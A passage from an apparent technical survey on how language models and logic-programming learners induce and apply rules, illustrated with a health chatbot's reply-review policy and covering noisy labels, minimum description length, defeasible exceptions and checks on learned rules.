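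GPT-4-turbo got 30% of new outputs right when given five examples and 96% when given the true function. It also did much better when it first wrote down its own function than when it worked directly from the examples. So for a rule with one multiplication and one addition, the model had difficulty finding the rule but could easily apply it.

A second test used an invented language in which "lug" means blue and "bluf" means "repeat the colour", so "lug bluf" becomes "blue blue". The true grammar helped every model except Llama-2-7b. But GPT-4-turbo and Llama-2-7b did better with rules they had written themselves, some of which were wrong, than with the true grammar. Perhaps a model follows its own wording more easily than someone else's. If so, a rule that works well for the model that wrote it may work less well for another model or for a person.

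The third test was translation between English and Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers. Most models made little use of a correct word list and grammar sketch, so having the right rules was not enough. Liu and colleagues also found that a model's ability to propose rules was generally unrelated to its ability to learn from examples.

The same rule is harder to apply to longer inputs. *Rethinking Evaluation* gave models a procedure for adding two numbers one digit at a time. Each step adds the last digits and the carry, writes down one digit of the result, and repeats the procedure on the remaining digits. Qwen3-32B got 90% of the sums right with five-digit numbers and 39% with 35-digit numbers. Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy fell from 82% to zero.

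A small, constant error rate at each step could explain most of Qwen3-32B's decline. A score of 90% after five steps corresponds to 97.9% accuracy per step. At that rate, 48% of the 35-digit sums would be right, not far above the actual 39%. For Llama-3.1-70B, the same calculation predicts 25%, so something else must have gone wrong on long numbers. The calculation is rough because it assumes the models got their answers by following the steps, whereas most of Qwen3-32B's correct five-digit sums came with incorrect working.

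A similar problem appeared in 500 yes-or-no questions about geometry, such as whether three points lie on a line. The prompt stated the test to apply. When only answers with sound working counted, Llama-3.1-70B scored 69.0% and OLMo-2-32B scored 17.6%. Only Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B gave sound working for nearly all their correct answers. A model can get half of yes-or-no questions right by guessing, and the same is true when the choices are "accept" and "reject".

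The best evidence on newer models comes from Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Factual Knowledge*. They wrote 4.94 million artificial rules, such as "if X is happy, then X will go to the forest". A model can't rely on common sense to apply these rules, so it has to use the ones it is given. Some questions require a single rule, others up to eight separate rules, and others a chain in which each conclusion leads to the next step.

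When the prompt contained only the rules a question needed, Qwen3-32B, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.1 answered 74% to 90% of questions exactly right, depending on the model and on whether the rules were in English or logic. The error rate on single rules can be much lower, because a question with eight rules requires the model to apply all eight correctly. A model that applies each rule correctly 98% of the time would get only 85% of those questions right.

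Irrelevant rules lowered accuracy more. With 1,000 rules in the prompt, the same three models averaged 51%, 67% and 68%. Two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored higher, at 73% and 78%, but chains of rules remained difficult. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 51% of the chained questions correctly when the rules were in logic and 64% when they were in English. Yu and colleagues didn't report the two newer models' results with only the necessary rules, so we can't tell how many of their errors came from picking the wrong rules and how many from misapplying the right ones.

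### Right answers without the right rule

Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *MIRAGE*, tested the second failure by asking two questions about the same examples. Each set of five examples followed one operation on a short list, such as turning [A, B, C] into [B + C, B + C, C]. One question asked for the rule, and the other asked for the output for a new list. These are the results for lists of three numbers:

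| Model | Rule right | New output right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 47% | 68% |
| GPT-4o | 41% | 68% |
| Claude 3.5 | 44% | 79% |

Claude 3.5 must have given the right output without the right rule on at least 35% of the problems, and on more if any of its correct rules came with wrong outputs. The difference between the rule and output scores was smaller in word problems, where both were low. With eight quantities to track, GPT-4o got 16% of the rules and 17% of the outputs right.

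Li and colleagues tested whether the models were guessing outputs, since a single output is easier to guess than a rule. They changed one example in each set so that it broke the rule, which should have had little effect on output accuracy if the models were guessing. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 66% to 15% on outputs and from 50% to 13% on rules.

This shows that the models were using the examples, but the two questions still aren't equally hard, because a rule must work for every list and an answer only has to be right for one. A wrong rule often gives right answers, as rule A does for six of the eight replies. Part of the difference in the table probably comes from wrong rules that happened to work on the new list.

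Li and colleagues found another explanation in how the models used nearby examples. A model that has seen [3, 3, 7] become [10, 10, 7] can often work out the output for [3, 4, 7] by adjusting that answer, without a general rule, but this works only for inputs close to the examples.

The same habit of following the nearest examples would give the wrong answer for a long reply that gives a clinician a dose without a source. The nearest examples are e1, e2 and e4, which each differ from the new reply in one feature. The reviewer rejected e1 and e2 and accepted e4, so a model that followed the majority would reject the new reply, whereas Rule C accepts it.

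Making a model use a rule can therefore lower its accuracy. In one comparison on lists, accuracy was 76% when the model answered directly and 56% when it had to state a rule and then reason from it. The rules were right 46% of the time in both cases. Qiu and colleagues' refinement loop, with three rounds of five rules, raised accuracy to 66% for rules and 79% for outputs. The drop thus seems to come largely from bad rules, which better search can improve.

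A newer test of the same failure is HERO'S JOURNEY, the text game in which Zheng and colleagues scored describing the rule separately from acting on it. Their score for acting multiplies the share of games won by the average efficiency of the wins. If trying every possibility would take n attempts and the player wins on attempt t, the efficiency is:

(n ÷ t − 1) ÷ (n − 1)

With five possibilities, a win on the first attempt scores 1, a win on the second scores 0.375, and a win on the last scores 0. Someone who knows the rule should usually win on the first attempt, and winning by working through every option adds little to the score.

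People led the best model by 13% on acting and by 30% on describing the rule. These margins are rough because there were only seven participants, but the larger gap in describing fits the results from *MIRAGE*. Among those who couldn't describe the rule, models acted more successfully than people. The people generally failed to win efficiently, whereas some models won in other ways, such as by copying a weapon that had worked before.

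Zheng and colleagues also tested whether models that know an answer can carry it out in the game. They asked two models to name the right weapon or sequence of steps in a single reply, then compared those scores with the models' scores for acting. GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.10 lower when acting in games about choosing items and 0.27 lower in games about ordering steps. Qwen3.5-27B scored 0.20 lower when acting in the item games but 0.11 higher in the ordering games, presumably because it could try again after a mistake.

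### Whether the stated rule drives the answers

A model could state a sensible rule but not use it to label the cases. In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) tested for this with 112 rules about coloured shapes. GPT-4 saw sets of objects labelled as "wudsy" (a made-up word) or not. For each new set, it stated the rule it had inferred and then labelled the objects. The researchers turned each stated rule into Python, corrected many of the translations by hand, and compared the program's labels with GPT-4's.

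Of the 112 rules, 34 combined simple features, as in "circle or blue". The other 78 also involved relations between objects, as in "the only blue object" or "the same shape as a yellow object".

| Measure | Simple features | Relations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels match its stated rule | 96.3% | 95.5% (in a sample of the rules) |
| GPT-4's labels are correct in the last quarter of the test | 93.4% | 68.7% |
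| GPT-4's final stated rule is equivalent to the true one | 44.1% | 0% |

GPT-4 nearly always labelled objects according to the rule it stated, but that rule was usually wrong. For "circle or blue", it wrote "blue or (yellow or green circle)", which is clumsy but equivalent because the objects come in only three colours. For "either a circle or blue, but not both", it listed large green circles and medium yellow circles, a rule that accounts for only 71% of the labels it had seen. It tended to string together features of the positive examples, and none of its final rules mentioned relations between objects.

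The 96% agreement does not rule out the third failure, because GPT-4 wrote down the rule immediately before the labels and may simply have followed it. On the simple rules, 98.7% of its later labels were right when it labelled objects without stating a rule, compared with 93.4% when it stated one. For relations, the figures were 73.7% and 68.7%. This suggests that GPT-4 was using information in the examples that its stated rules left out. Its stated rule may therefore describe its labelling well when it states the rule first, but less well when it does not.

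Loo and colleagues take the high agreement as evidence that the rule and the labels come from the same representation inside the model. They also cite earlier work in which models wrote plausible explanations for whatever answers they were instructed to choose. A developer who asks for an explanation after the label therefore has weaker evidence than one who asks for the rule first and checks the labels against it.

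A model can also lose details when it puts what it has noticed into words. *Think Through a Bottleneck* (2026) describes a test on puzzles about pairs of phrases in different languages. The benchmark forbids code, and a separate model applies the written rule. According to the paper, stating the rule in English discards subtle but critical details, and each revision loses more.

Suppose a model sees the eight replies, writes the rule "reject unsupported medical advice" and labels them all correctly. The examples make clear that the rule covers only doses given to laypeople, but a fresh copy of the model that sees only the rule might reject e5, which gives unsourced advice but no dose. The rule is then incomplete, and telling the fresh copy to be more careful won't help.

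### People, reasoning models and code

Long procedures are difficult for anyone working without paper or a computer. Qiu and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people got about 80% of the items right on a task like MiniSCAN, with individual scores from 65% to 88%. If a typical person had a 0.8 probability of getting each of ten items right, they would get all ten right only 11% of the time, so most people would also fail on the strict score on which GPT-4 got zero. The comparison is approximate because the two setups differed, but it suggests that people would have an application gap too.

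Like language models, people can learn to answer correctly without being able to state the rule they use. In the original experiment behind Loo and colleagues' test, human participants were asked to describe their rules, and their descriptions were generally much less specific than the rules they seemed to be using. A reviewer who relies on a written rule therefore has the same problem whether a person or a model wrote it.

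Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, should execute procedures better than the GPT-4 of 2023, but there is little direct evidence on how much better. Berman's success on ARC-AGI-2, where copies of Grok-4 followed English instructions, shows that such a model can usefully carry out rules written in English. But OpenAI's o3 stated the intended rule for more of Beger's image puzzles than it solved. Some of that difference may come from misreading the images.

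More reasoning doesn't help at every stage. *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether models could discover hidden special rules in chess and three other games. On one chess rule, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored 55% to 65%, while their reasoning counterparts scored below 25%. The test was about finding rules, so reasoning may still help models apply them. But a developer can't assume that the best model for applying a rule is also the best for finding one.

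Code tools are a more certain way to improve how a model applies its rule. If the model writes the rule as a program and runs it, the program applies the rule instead of the model, and 35-digit sums are no harder than five-digit ones. The model can still translate the rule into code incorrectly, as GPT-4 often did on the ARC grids. A program also can't decide by itself whether a reply is condescending, so applying such a rule still depends on how well the model judges.

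### Testing the interpreter before relying on it

A program should execute as much of the rule as possible. For rule C, the login records show who asked, and a program can combine the conditions, so a model only has to decide whether the reply gives a dose and whether it cites a source. Using a program also costs less. Qiu and colleagues report that a MiniSCAN task cost 4.5 cents when a program tested the rules and 26.7 cents when GPT-4 did.

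For the part that needs judgement, the service can compare the model with people who apply the same written rule carefully:

1. Two people independently apply the rule to a sample of new replies. They follow the rule even where they disagree with it. If one of them rejects a reply for being rude, the comparison no longer measures how well anyone applies rule C.
2. They discuss the replies on which they differed and put the decisions into the rule. For example, they might add that "a couple of tablets" counts as a dose.
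3. They apply the revised rule to a fresh sample.
4. The model labels the fresh sample from the revised rule alone, one reply at a time and without the original examples.

Suppose the fresh sample contains 100 replies, with these results:

| | Model rejects | Model accepts |
|---|---|---|
| People reject | 7 | 3 |
| People accept | 2 | 88 |

The model agrees with the people on 95 replies, which sounds good. But a model that accepted everything would agree on 90. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

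κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

People reject 10% of the replies and the model rejects 9%, so by chance they would both reject 0.9% and both accept 81.9%. Kappa is therefore (0.95 − 0.828) ÷ (1 − 0.828), or 0.71. A model that accepted everything would score 0, and perfect agreement would score 1. The table also shows that the model missed three of the ten replies it should have rejected, which matters more for a health service than either overall figure.

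How closely a model can agree with human graders depends on how well the graders agree with each other. Zheng and colleagues measured both when they used Qwen3.5-27B to grade the rules that players had described. Two people graded 99 of the descriptions, and their agreement was 0.80 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa. The model's agreement with them was 0.84 and 0.79, about the same as their agreement with each other. If the two people had agreed poorly, the wording of the grading scheme would have needed work before anyone could attribute poor agreement to the model.

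Ten rejected replies are too few to show that the model is reliable. A model that misses 5% of the replies it should reject still has about a 5% chance of catching 59 in a row, so the service would need about 59 such replies without a miss to be reasonably confident that the miss rate is below 5%. If one reply in ten should be rejected, that means labelling nearly 600 replies, unless the service deliberately looks for replies that mention medicines. It would also have to repeat the test when it switches models, because the new model may apply the same wording differently.

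## Dealing with noisy labels and exceptions

Rule C's last condition is based on one reply, in which the reviewer accepted e4, which gives a clinician a dose without a source. No other reply separates rule C from rule B. If the reviewer meant to accept e4, the service needs an exception for clinicians. If the reviewer clicked the wrong button, rule B is right, and rule C's exception will let through every unsourced dose that a clinician asks about.

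A learner that accepts only a perfect fit picks rule C either way. Other wrong labels do more damage. If the reviewer carelessly accepts another reply with exactly the same features as e1, no rule can reject e1 and accept the other reply, so the original Popper would search the whole hypothesis space and return nothing.

### Trading length against mistakes

A noise-tolerant learner allows mistakes but counts them against a rule, along with the rule's length. In the simplest version, each condition and each mistake adds one penalty point. Rule B has two conditions and one mistake, and rule C has three conditions and no mistakes, so both get 3 points, and the one ambiguous reply isn't enough to choose between them.

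Suppose the reviewer accepts a second reply, e9, that also gives a clinician a dose without a source. Rule B now makes two mistakes and costs 4, while rule C still costs 3.

This is a form of the minimum description length (MDL) principle, which Rissanen proposed in 1978. To send the reviewer's decisions to someone who already has the replies, you could send a rule and then list the replies on which it is wrong. A longer rule is worth sending only if it shortens the list by more than its own extra length. The best rule h for the examples E therefore minimises L(h) + L(E|h), where L(h) is the length of the rule and L(E|h) is the length of the list.

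Hocquette, Niskanen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning MDL Logic Programs from Noisy Data*, built this trade into Popper. They measure a program's size in literals, so the head of each rule counts too:

cost(h) = size(h) + false positives + false negatives

The last column below assumes that the service has two replies of each of the original eight kinds, with the same decisions.

| Rule | Literals | Mistakes on the eight | Cost | Cost with e9 added | Cost with 16 replies |
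|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule (accept everything) | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Rule A | 2 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Rule B | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Rule C | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Rules B and C still tie on the eight replies, but having no rule scores better than either. Three rejected replies are too few to justify a rule with four literals, and e9 doesn't help because the reviewer accepted it. With 16 replies, rule C scores best.

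Hocquette and colleagues note that the three terms can have different weights. If the penalty for wrongly accepting a reply is 2 points, the total penalty on the original eight replies is 6 for having no rule and still 4 for each of the other three rules. This weight eliminates the useless option of having no rule, but it can't break the tie between B and C. Breaking the tie requires more evidence about clinicians or a decision about how much a wrong rejection matters.

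### Popper with wrong labels

Popper's original constraints are unsafe when labels may be wrong. After the rule "gives_dose" wrongly rejects e3, Popper excludes every more general program, even though e3's label may be wrong. *Learning Logic Programs From Noisy Failures* (Wahlig, 2022) made a first attempt to relax the constraints. Its system, Noisy Popper, handled wrong labels better than Popper but ran more slowly, and according to Hocquette and colleagues it can learn only small programs.

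Their own system, MaxSynth, changes Popper in three places:

1. It keeps partial programs that cover some positive examples, even if they also cover negative ones.
2. It combines them with a MaxSAT solver, which looks for the combination with the lowest total cost.
3. It excludes a program only when that program can't be part of a cheapest solution.

For example, the rule "long" covers two rejected replies, e1 and e2. Any more specific version covers at most those two and has at least three literals. Leaving both replies as mistakes would carry a smaller penalty, so MaxSynth never needs to test the longer versions. On one game with 10% wrong labels, such constraints reduced the number of programs tested from 21,025 to 136, and the learning time from 109 seconds to 2.

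Hocquette and colleagues prove that MaxSynth returns a program with the minimum description length if it runs to completion. They tested it by flipping a share of the training labels at random and measuring accuracy on new examples. Each cell gives the percentage accuracy with 0%, 10% and 20% of the labels flipped.

| Task | MaxSynth | Popper | Aleph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules of rock, paper, scissors | 100, 100, 100 | 100, 63, 59 | 100, 73, 50 |
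| A puzzle about structures of pieces (zendo2) | 100, 100, 100 | 100, 64, 58 | 100, 65, 60 |
| Dropping the first k items of a list | 100, 100, 100 | 100, 54, 54 | 55, 50, 50 |
| Rules of the game "minimal decay" | 75, 65, 58 | 100, 76, 68 | 100, 85, 73 |

MaxSynth was significantly more accurate than Popper on 25 of 42 combinations of task and noise level, and significantly less accurate on four. Aleph ran with its default settings, so tuning might have improved its scores.

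The last row shows that MaxSynth can treat real exceptions as errors. With no wrong labels, it chose a program of five literals that missed two positive examples, for a total of 7 literals and errors. Popper found a program of 11 literals that was right on every test example. Explaining the two missed cases took six more literals, so the longer program would have had the lower total only if the training data had contained more than six such cases.

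Random label flips are the easy kind of noise because they rarely form a pattern. If a reviewer accepted every reply to a clinician without reading it, those labels would form a perfect pattern, and MaxSynth would learn it as readily as a real policy, given enough examples.

### Choosing the cost

The exchange rate of one literal for one mistake is convenient but arbitrary. Picking out one wrong label among 1,000 replies takes about 10 bits of information (log₂ 1,000), whereas naming one of four predicates takes only 2 bits. Sharma, Dumančić and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Logical Rules Using Minimum Message Length*, therefore calculate the length of the whole message in bits. A predicate that is true more often costs less to name:

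cost of naming p = −log₂(facts that use p ÷ all facts)

The four predicates that Popper used for the eight replies have 21 facts, including six for layperson and four for long. Naming layperson takes 1.8 bits and naming long takes 2.4, so the method favours the condition that applies more widely. Sharma and colleagues report that it performs as well as the simpler measure on noisy data, and better when examples are few or one label is much rarer than the other. It can also learn from positive examples alone.

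*An Empirical Comparison of Cost Functions in Inductive Logic Programming* (Hocquette and Cropper, 2026) is the broadest comparison so far. It ran Popper with seven cost functions on more than 1,000 tasks, with no time limit, so each run ended with a provably best program for its cost function. No cost function was best in every case. Minimising mistakes alone and minimising length plus mistakes did best overall, but length plus mistakes did poorly when there were few positive examples, as it does on the eight replies. Preferring shorter programs sometimes improved accuracy on new examples and sometimes reduced it.

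Some cost functions rank types of error in strict order. One minimises false negatives first and considers false positives only to break ties, which suits tasks such as detecting disease. A health service might favour this order because its false negatives are bad replies that reach patients, but one good reply marked "reject" by mistake could then force the learner to choose a rule that rejects hundreds of other good replies.

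### Penalties for single examples

Sometimes the developer knows which labels to trust. ILASP, the system that learns answer set programs, lets the user attach a penalty to each example. As *The ILASP system for Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs* (2020) explains, it then looks for the program with the lowest sum of its own length and the penalties of the examples it gets wrong. (Wahlig lists ILASP among the systems that can't handle noise, but its developers had described these penalties by 2018.)

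If an example has an infinite penalty, the learned rule must fit it. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) still uses such penalties. If the reviewer has rechecked e4 and confirmed the decision, the service can give e4 an infinite penalty, which rules out rule B. If e4 came from a trainee, a penalty of 0.5 would make rule B the better choice, with a total of 3.5 against 4.

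Penalties can also keep the learner from ignoring a rare label. *Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs from Noisy Examples* (2018) warns that when one label is much rarer than the other, the learner is likely to treat all the rare examples as noise. To prevent this, it gives those examples larger penalties. If one chatbot reply in 50 deserves rejection and all the penalties are equal, the learner may well produce no rule.

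### Rules that give way to exceptions

Once the service decides that clinicians are a real exception, it needs a way to write exceptions down. A defeasible rule applies by default, except in stated cases. Logic programs express such rules through negation as failure. The condition `not from_clinician(X)` succeeds when the Prolog engine tries to prove `from_clinician(X)` and fails.

A later fact can therefore overturn a conclusion, which never happens in classical logic. If there is no record of who asked, the engine treats the person as a layperson and rejects an unsourced dose. If someone then adds `from_clinician(e1)`, the engine no longer concludes `reject(e1)`. The default matters for safety, because a missing record would let the reply through if the developer had written `layperson(X)` as the condition instead.

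Exceptions can have exceptions of their own. Suppose the reviewer still rejects an unsourced dose for a clinician if the patient is a child:

```
reject(X) :- gives_dose(X), not cites_source(X), not ab1(X).
ab1(X) :- from_clinician(X), not ab2(X).
ab2(X) :- child_patient(X).
```

Here `ab` stands for "abnormal". When a clinician asks about a child, ab2 holds, so ab1 fails and the default applies again. When the question is about an adult, ab2 fails, so ab1 holds and the engine accepts the reply. The same policy can be written as two rules without the extra predicates, using eight literals instead of nine. But in the nested version, a doctor who disagrees with the policy on children can delete the last line without changing the rest.

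ILASP can learn rules with "not" directly. The FOLD family of learners, which Gopal Gupta's group at the University of Texas at Dallas began developing in 2017, adapts FOIL to build defaults and exceptions in turn. Suppose the learner may use only gives_dose, cites_source and from_clinician:

1. It picks gives_dose, which covers all three rejected replies but also e3 and e4.
2. No further condition helps, because none of the rejected replies has a source or went to a clinician.
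3. It swaps the labels, so that e3 and e4 become the positive examples and e1, e2 and e7 the negative ones, and learns what sets e3 and e4 apart.

The result is rule C in another form:

```
reject(X) :- gives_dose(X), not ab1(X).
ab1(X) :- cites_source(X).
ab1(X) :- from_clinician(X).
```

Repeating the third step inside an exception produces nested exceptions. The method is fast and its output is easy to read, but swapping the labels doesn't show that e4 is a real exception, and the clause about clinicians is still based on one reply.

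### Wrong examples and language models

Language models have no built-in penalty for long rules, and the usual refinement loop scores rules only on how well they fit the examples. Qiu and colleagues tested how wrong examples affect this loop. In their list puzzles, which have eight examples each, they changed one or two numbers in the outputs of one, two or four examples. GPT-4 with the full loop did substantially worse with even one wrong example. Telling it that some examples might be wrong helped, but it still did much worse than with correct examples.

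For three other combinations of model and setting, the table shows the exact percentage of puzzles on which the rule was correct for every new item.

| Model and setting | No wrong examples | 1 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, one rule, no revision | 42.4 | 38.8 | 23.6 | 12.4 |
| GPT-3.5, full loop | 35.6 | 15.6 | 12.8 | 12.0 |
| Claude 2, full loop | 36.0 | 13.2 | 8.0 | 4.4 |

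With one wrong example, GPT-4 lost less than four points when it wrote a single rule, while the weaker models lost about 20 in the full loop. The loop probably increased the loss, though this isn't a clean test because the models differ. When one example in eight is wrong, the correct rule fits only the other seven. The program then counts the eighth as the rule's mistake and prompts the model for a better rule, but any rule that fits all eight is wrong.

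Wrong examples also make people's rules worse. Qiu and colleagues had people write rules for 50 of the puzzles, and other people compared those rules with GPT-4's. With one wrong example and no warning, the share of GPT-4's rules that the judges rated equal or better fell by 18% for clarity and 58% for how well the rule matched the examples. The share for human rules fell by 8% and 39%. With a warning, GPT-4 again lost more on clarity, but people lost slightly more on matching the examples (34%, against 31% for GPT-4).

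These ratings are weak evidence of a difference between GPT-4 and people. The judges barely agreed with one another about clarity, with a kappa of 0.15. Also, a correct rule can't match a wrong example, so a lower score for matching the examples may not mean a worse rule. The drop in accuracy on new items is more reliable, and *MIRAGE* also found a drop in GPT-4o when one example in five broke the pattern. All these models are now old, and newer ones may well be better at ignoring a stray example.

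Qiu and colleagues also found that GPT-4 tended to repair a rule by keeping it and adding an exception for the example that didn't fit. In one puzzle, it first wrote "Remove the value 2 from the input list." After seeing its mistakes, it changed the rule to remove 6 if the list contained a 6, and otherwise to remove 2. Adding exceptions this way will not produce the right rule if the first idea is completely wrong.

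### Hidden special rules

The opposite failure is to miss a real exception. *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* gave models records of games in which special rules replaced or overrode some of the ordinary ones. In blackjack, for example, a three-card straight flush might win automatically, regardless of the usual count. In chess, one type of piece might move any distance in a straight line and then one square diagonally. The models saw about a dozen moves, with each piece appearing at least three times, and had to state the rules.

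Most models got over 90% of the ordinary rules right. They did much worse on the special rules, and the reasoning models did worst. On one chess rule, for example, the reasoning models scored less than half as high as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, and the paper reports similar gaps in the other three games.

The paper explains the gap with a simple model of reasoning as repeated correction. If eₖ is the error in the model's current belief after k steps, then:

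eₖ = (1 − γα) × eₖ₋₁ − γε

Here γ is how far each step moves the belief, α is how well the step's question is aimed (from −1 to 1), and ε is random noise. Ignoring noise, with γ = 0.5, each step removes 40% of the error if α = 0.8 and adds 20% if α = −0.4. Reasoning that starts with the question of how a bishop would make the move can thus lead a model further from the answer. The equation also implies that even well-aimed reasoning has a best length, after which noise outweighs the gains. It describes how such a failure could happen, but a language model's beliefs may not behave like numbers in this way.

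Differences in model size and the choice of judge complicate the comparison of models. Two of the four reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ, were versions with 32 billion parameters, far smaller than DeepSeek-V3. Size can't explain the whole result, though, because OpenAI's o3 was not a small model. GPT-4o judged whether each stated rule was right, although it was also one of the models under test. The result dates from May 2025 and may not hold for the reasoning models of late 2026. *HERO'S JOURNEY*, a 2026 text game in which one role overrides the usual choice of weapon, could be used to test those newer models.

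### Telling an exception from a patch

A patch and a real exception can look identical on the examples that produced them. For instance, "unless a clinician asked" and "unless the reply is about ibuprofen" might both excuse e4 and nothing else. They would excuse different replies beyond those examples, so telling them apart requires more cases of the same kind.

Suppose the reviewer makes a slip on 5% of replies, and that before seeing e4 the developer thought there was a 20% chance that clinicians were exempt. Suppose also that rules B and C are the only possibilities. Bayes' rule then gives these chances that the exception is real:

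| Replies to clinicians with a dose and no source | Chance that the exception is real |
|---|---|
| None yet | 20% |
| e4 accepted | 83% |
| e4 and a second reply accepted | 99% |
| e4 accepted, a second reply rejected | 20% |

One more label can therefore nearly settle the question or put us back where we started. The calculation assumes that labeling mistakes are independent, so a different reviewer should label the second reply without seeing the decision on e4. Asking the original reviewer to check e4 again takes less work and will catch a wrong click, but people tend to defend decisions they have already made.

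The new reply should match e4 on the recorded features, including length at least at first, and differ in everything else, such as the medicine and the wording. If the new reply were long and the reviewer rejected it, the developer wouldn't know whether e4's label was a mistake or whether clinicians are exempt only for short replies.

The service can probably find such replies in its own logs, because a program can search for clinicians' questions and use a rough pattern to pick out doses. In the list puzzle, the equivalent would be a few new lists containing both a 6 and a 2. An exception in free English, such as "unless the tone is reassuring", takes more work because a person or a model must first find replies it covers.

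A refinement loop can apply the same test automatically by rejecting any exception that helps with only one example. The length-plus-mistakes cost already does this in a mild form, since adding a condition that fixes one mistake leaves the cost unchanged. An exception written as a separate clause adds three literals, so it must correct at least four cases to lower the cost. Zhou and colleagues' method for long documents has a similar safeguard, because it chooses its final rules on separate validation data, where an exception added to fit one document is unlikely to help.

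Sometimes no further cases are available, perhaps because clinicians rarely ask about doses or the reviewer has left. The service can then keep rule B as the default and have a person review any answer that gives a clinician a dose without a source. That person's decisions will supply the missing labels.

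## Checking whether the rule is the right one

Suppose a second reviewer confirms the decision on e4, so that all eight labels are sound and rule C fits every one. Other rules fit them too, including rule D, which rejects a reply that gives a dose if a clinician asked and it names a source, or if a layperson asked and it names none. Rule D rejects e1, e2 and e7, which give laypeople a dose without a source. It accepts e3, which gives a layperson a dose with a source, and e4, which gives a clinician a dose without one. It also accepts the other three replies, because they give no dose.

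Rules C and D disagree only about replies that give a clinician a dose with a source. Rule C accepts them and rule D rejects them. Rule D seems perverse for a health service, but no label counts against it, because none of the eight labelled replies is of this kind.

Many more rules fit the eight replies. The four recorded features can combine in 16 ways, and the replies cover only seven of them, because e1 and e2 have the same features. A rule can treat each of the other nine combinations either way, so 2⁹ = 512 rules get all eight replies right. Even among rules that ignore length, four fit. This problem is called underdetermination.

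A developer can check a rule in five ways, roughly in order of effort:

| Check | Rule in logic | Rule in English | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run it on the examples | Finds every mistake, if the facts are right | Scores the rule and its reader together | Every other rule that fits |
| Test it on a holdout | Estimates the error rate on similar replies | Does the same, but for one reader only | Rare kinds of reply |
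| Compare its length with rivals | Works within one fixed set of predicates | Means little, because vague rules are short | Whether the true rule is short |
| Read it | Exposes odd conditions, if the reader knows what the predicates mean | Is easier, but two readers may understand it differently | Faults that sound sensible |
| Ask about a case that separates it from rivals | A program can find the cases | Someone must first judge how each rule applies to the case | Rules that nobody has listed |

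### Examples and holdouts

Running the rules on the eight replies takes almost no effort and eliminates rules A and B. Rule C gives the reviewer's label for all eight. This is an exact result about the recorded facts if rule C is a logic clause, but if it is an English sentence, it shows only that one reader, applying it once, reached those labels.

A holdout tests the rule on replies that weren't used to learn it. Suppose that 1% of the chatbot's replies give a clinician a dose with a source. A random holdout of 50 replies has a 61% chance of containing none of them (0.99⁵⁰), in which case rules C and D would get the same score. The reviewer would have to label 299 replies to have a 95% chance of including at least one. Even then, if rule C is right, rule D will score about 99% although it would block every sourced dose that a clinician asks for.

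Chan and Cotterell (2026), in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, give a bound on how wrong a rule can be after it has fitted N randomly chosen examples:

error rate ≤ (ln(1/p) + ln(1/δ)) ÷ N

p is the probability that the learner assigned to the rule before seeing the examples, and δ is the chance that the bound fails because the sample was unlucky. With p = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the numerator is 4.6 + 3.0 = 7.6. The upper bound on the rule's error rate on new replies is then 95% for N = 8, which is useless, and 2.5% for N = 300.

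If the developer chooses one rule before looking at the holdout, the term with p disappears and 300 replies without a mistake give a bound of 1%. But if the developer tries 100 rules on the same holdout and keeps one that passes, the bound returns to 2.5%. A refinement loop that uses the holdout in every round has the same problem.

All these figures assume that future replies resemble the holdout and, for an English rule, that the same reader applies it.

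### Short and long rules that both fit

*INDUCTION* (Batzoglou, 2026) measured whether short rules are more likely to hold up on new cases. Each of the 375 problems in the main test has four to ten small "worlds" with 5 to 12 objects each. The objects have properties and relations, and some are labelled. A language model must write one formula in first-order logic (logic with "every" and "some") that picks out exactly the labelled objects in every world.

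The labels come from a planted formula that is hidden from the model. To test every formula that had fitted all the training worlds, Batzoglou generated five new worlds for each problem and labelled them with the planted formula. A formula matched a new world only if it labelled every object correctly.

The table divides the formulas by length, which Batzoglou measured roughly as the number of symbols. A "short" formula is at most one symbol longer than the planted formula.

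| Model | Formulas that fitted the training worlds | New worlds matched, short formulas | New worlds matched, longer formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 181 | 97.7% | 36.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 156 | 88.7% | 14.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79 | 84.8% | 23.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59 | 83.6% | 53.3% |

GPT-5.2 wrote formulas that fitted the training worlds on 43.7% of the problems. More than half of these formulas were over 25 symbols longer than the planted formula. Formulas this long often split the objects into separate cases, which is similar to memorising answers.

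The table exaggerates the advantage of short formulas. Some of them can't fail because they are exact copies of the planted formula, and the long ones may come from harder problems. Batzoglou therefore also compared different formulas for the same problem and left out the exact copies. On the 42 problems that had both kinds, the short formulas matched 86.0% of the new worlds and the longer ones 9.9%.

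Outside a benchmark, nobody knows how long the true rule is, so a developer can only compare the rules that fit and choose the shortest. Batzoglou also tested this approach on 100 problems. The shortest formula matched 73.5% of the new worlds, and the longest matched 39.4%. The shortest did better on 43% of the problems, worse on 6%, and tied on the rest. Choosing the shortest was therefore a sensible strategy, but its advantage was much smaller than the first comparison suggests.

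The planted formulas in these tests came from about 200 fairly compact templates, so none were very long, whereas a hospital's real policy might have ten exceptions.

Short formulas also failed when the examples were poor. In another version of the task, a formula had to match about eight worlds and not match about two others. Many wrong formulas, including simple ones, could do this. Even the short formulas that passed matched only 5% to 13% of new worlds, depending on the model.

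For the eight replies, length favours rule C. It has four literals, while rule D needs two clauses and eight literals:

```
reject(X) :- gives_dose(X), not cites_source(X), not from_clinician(X).
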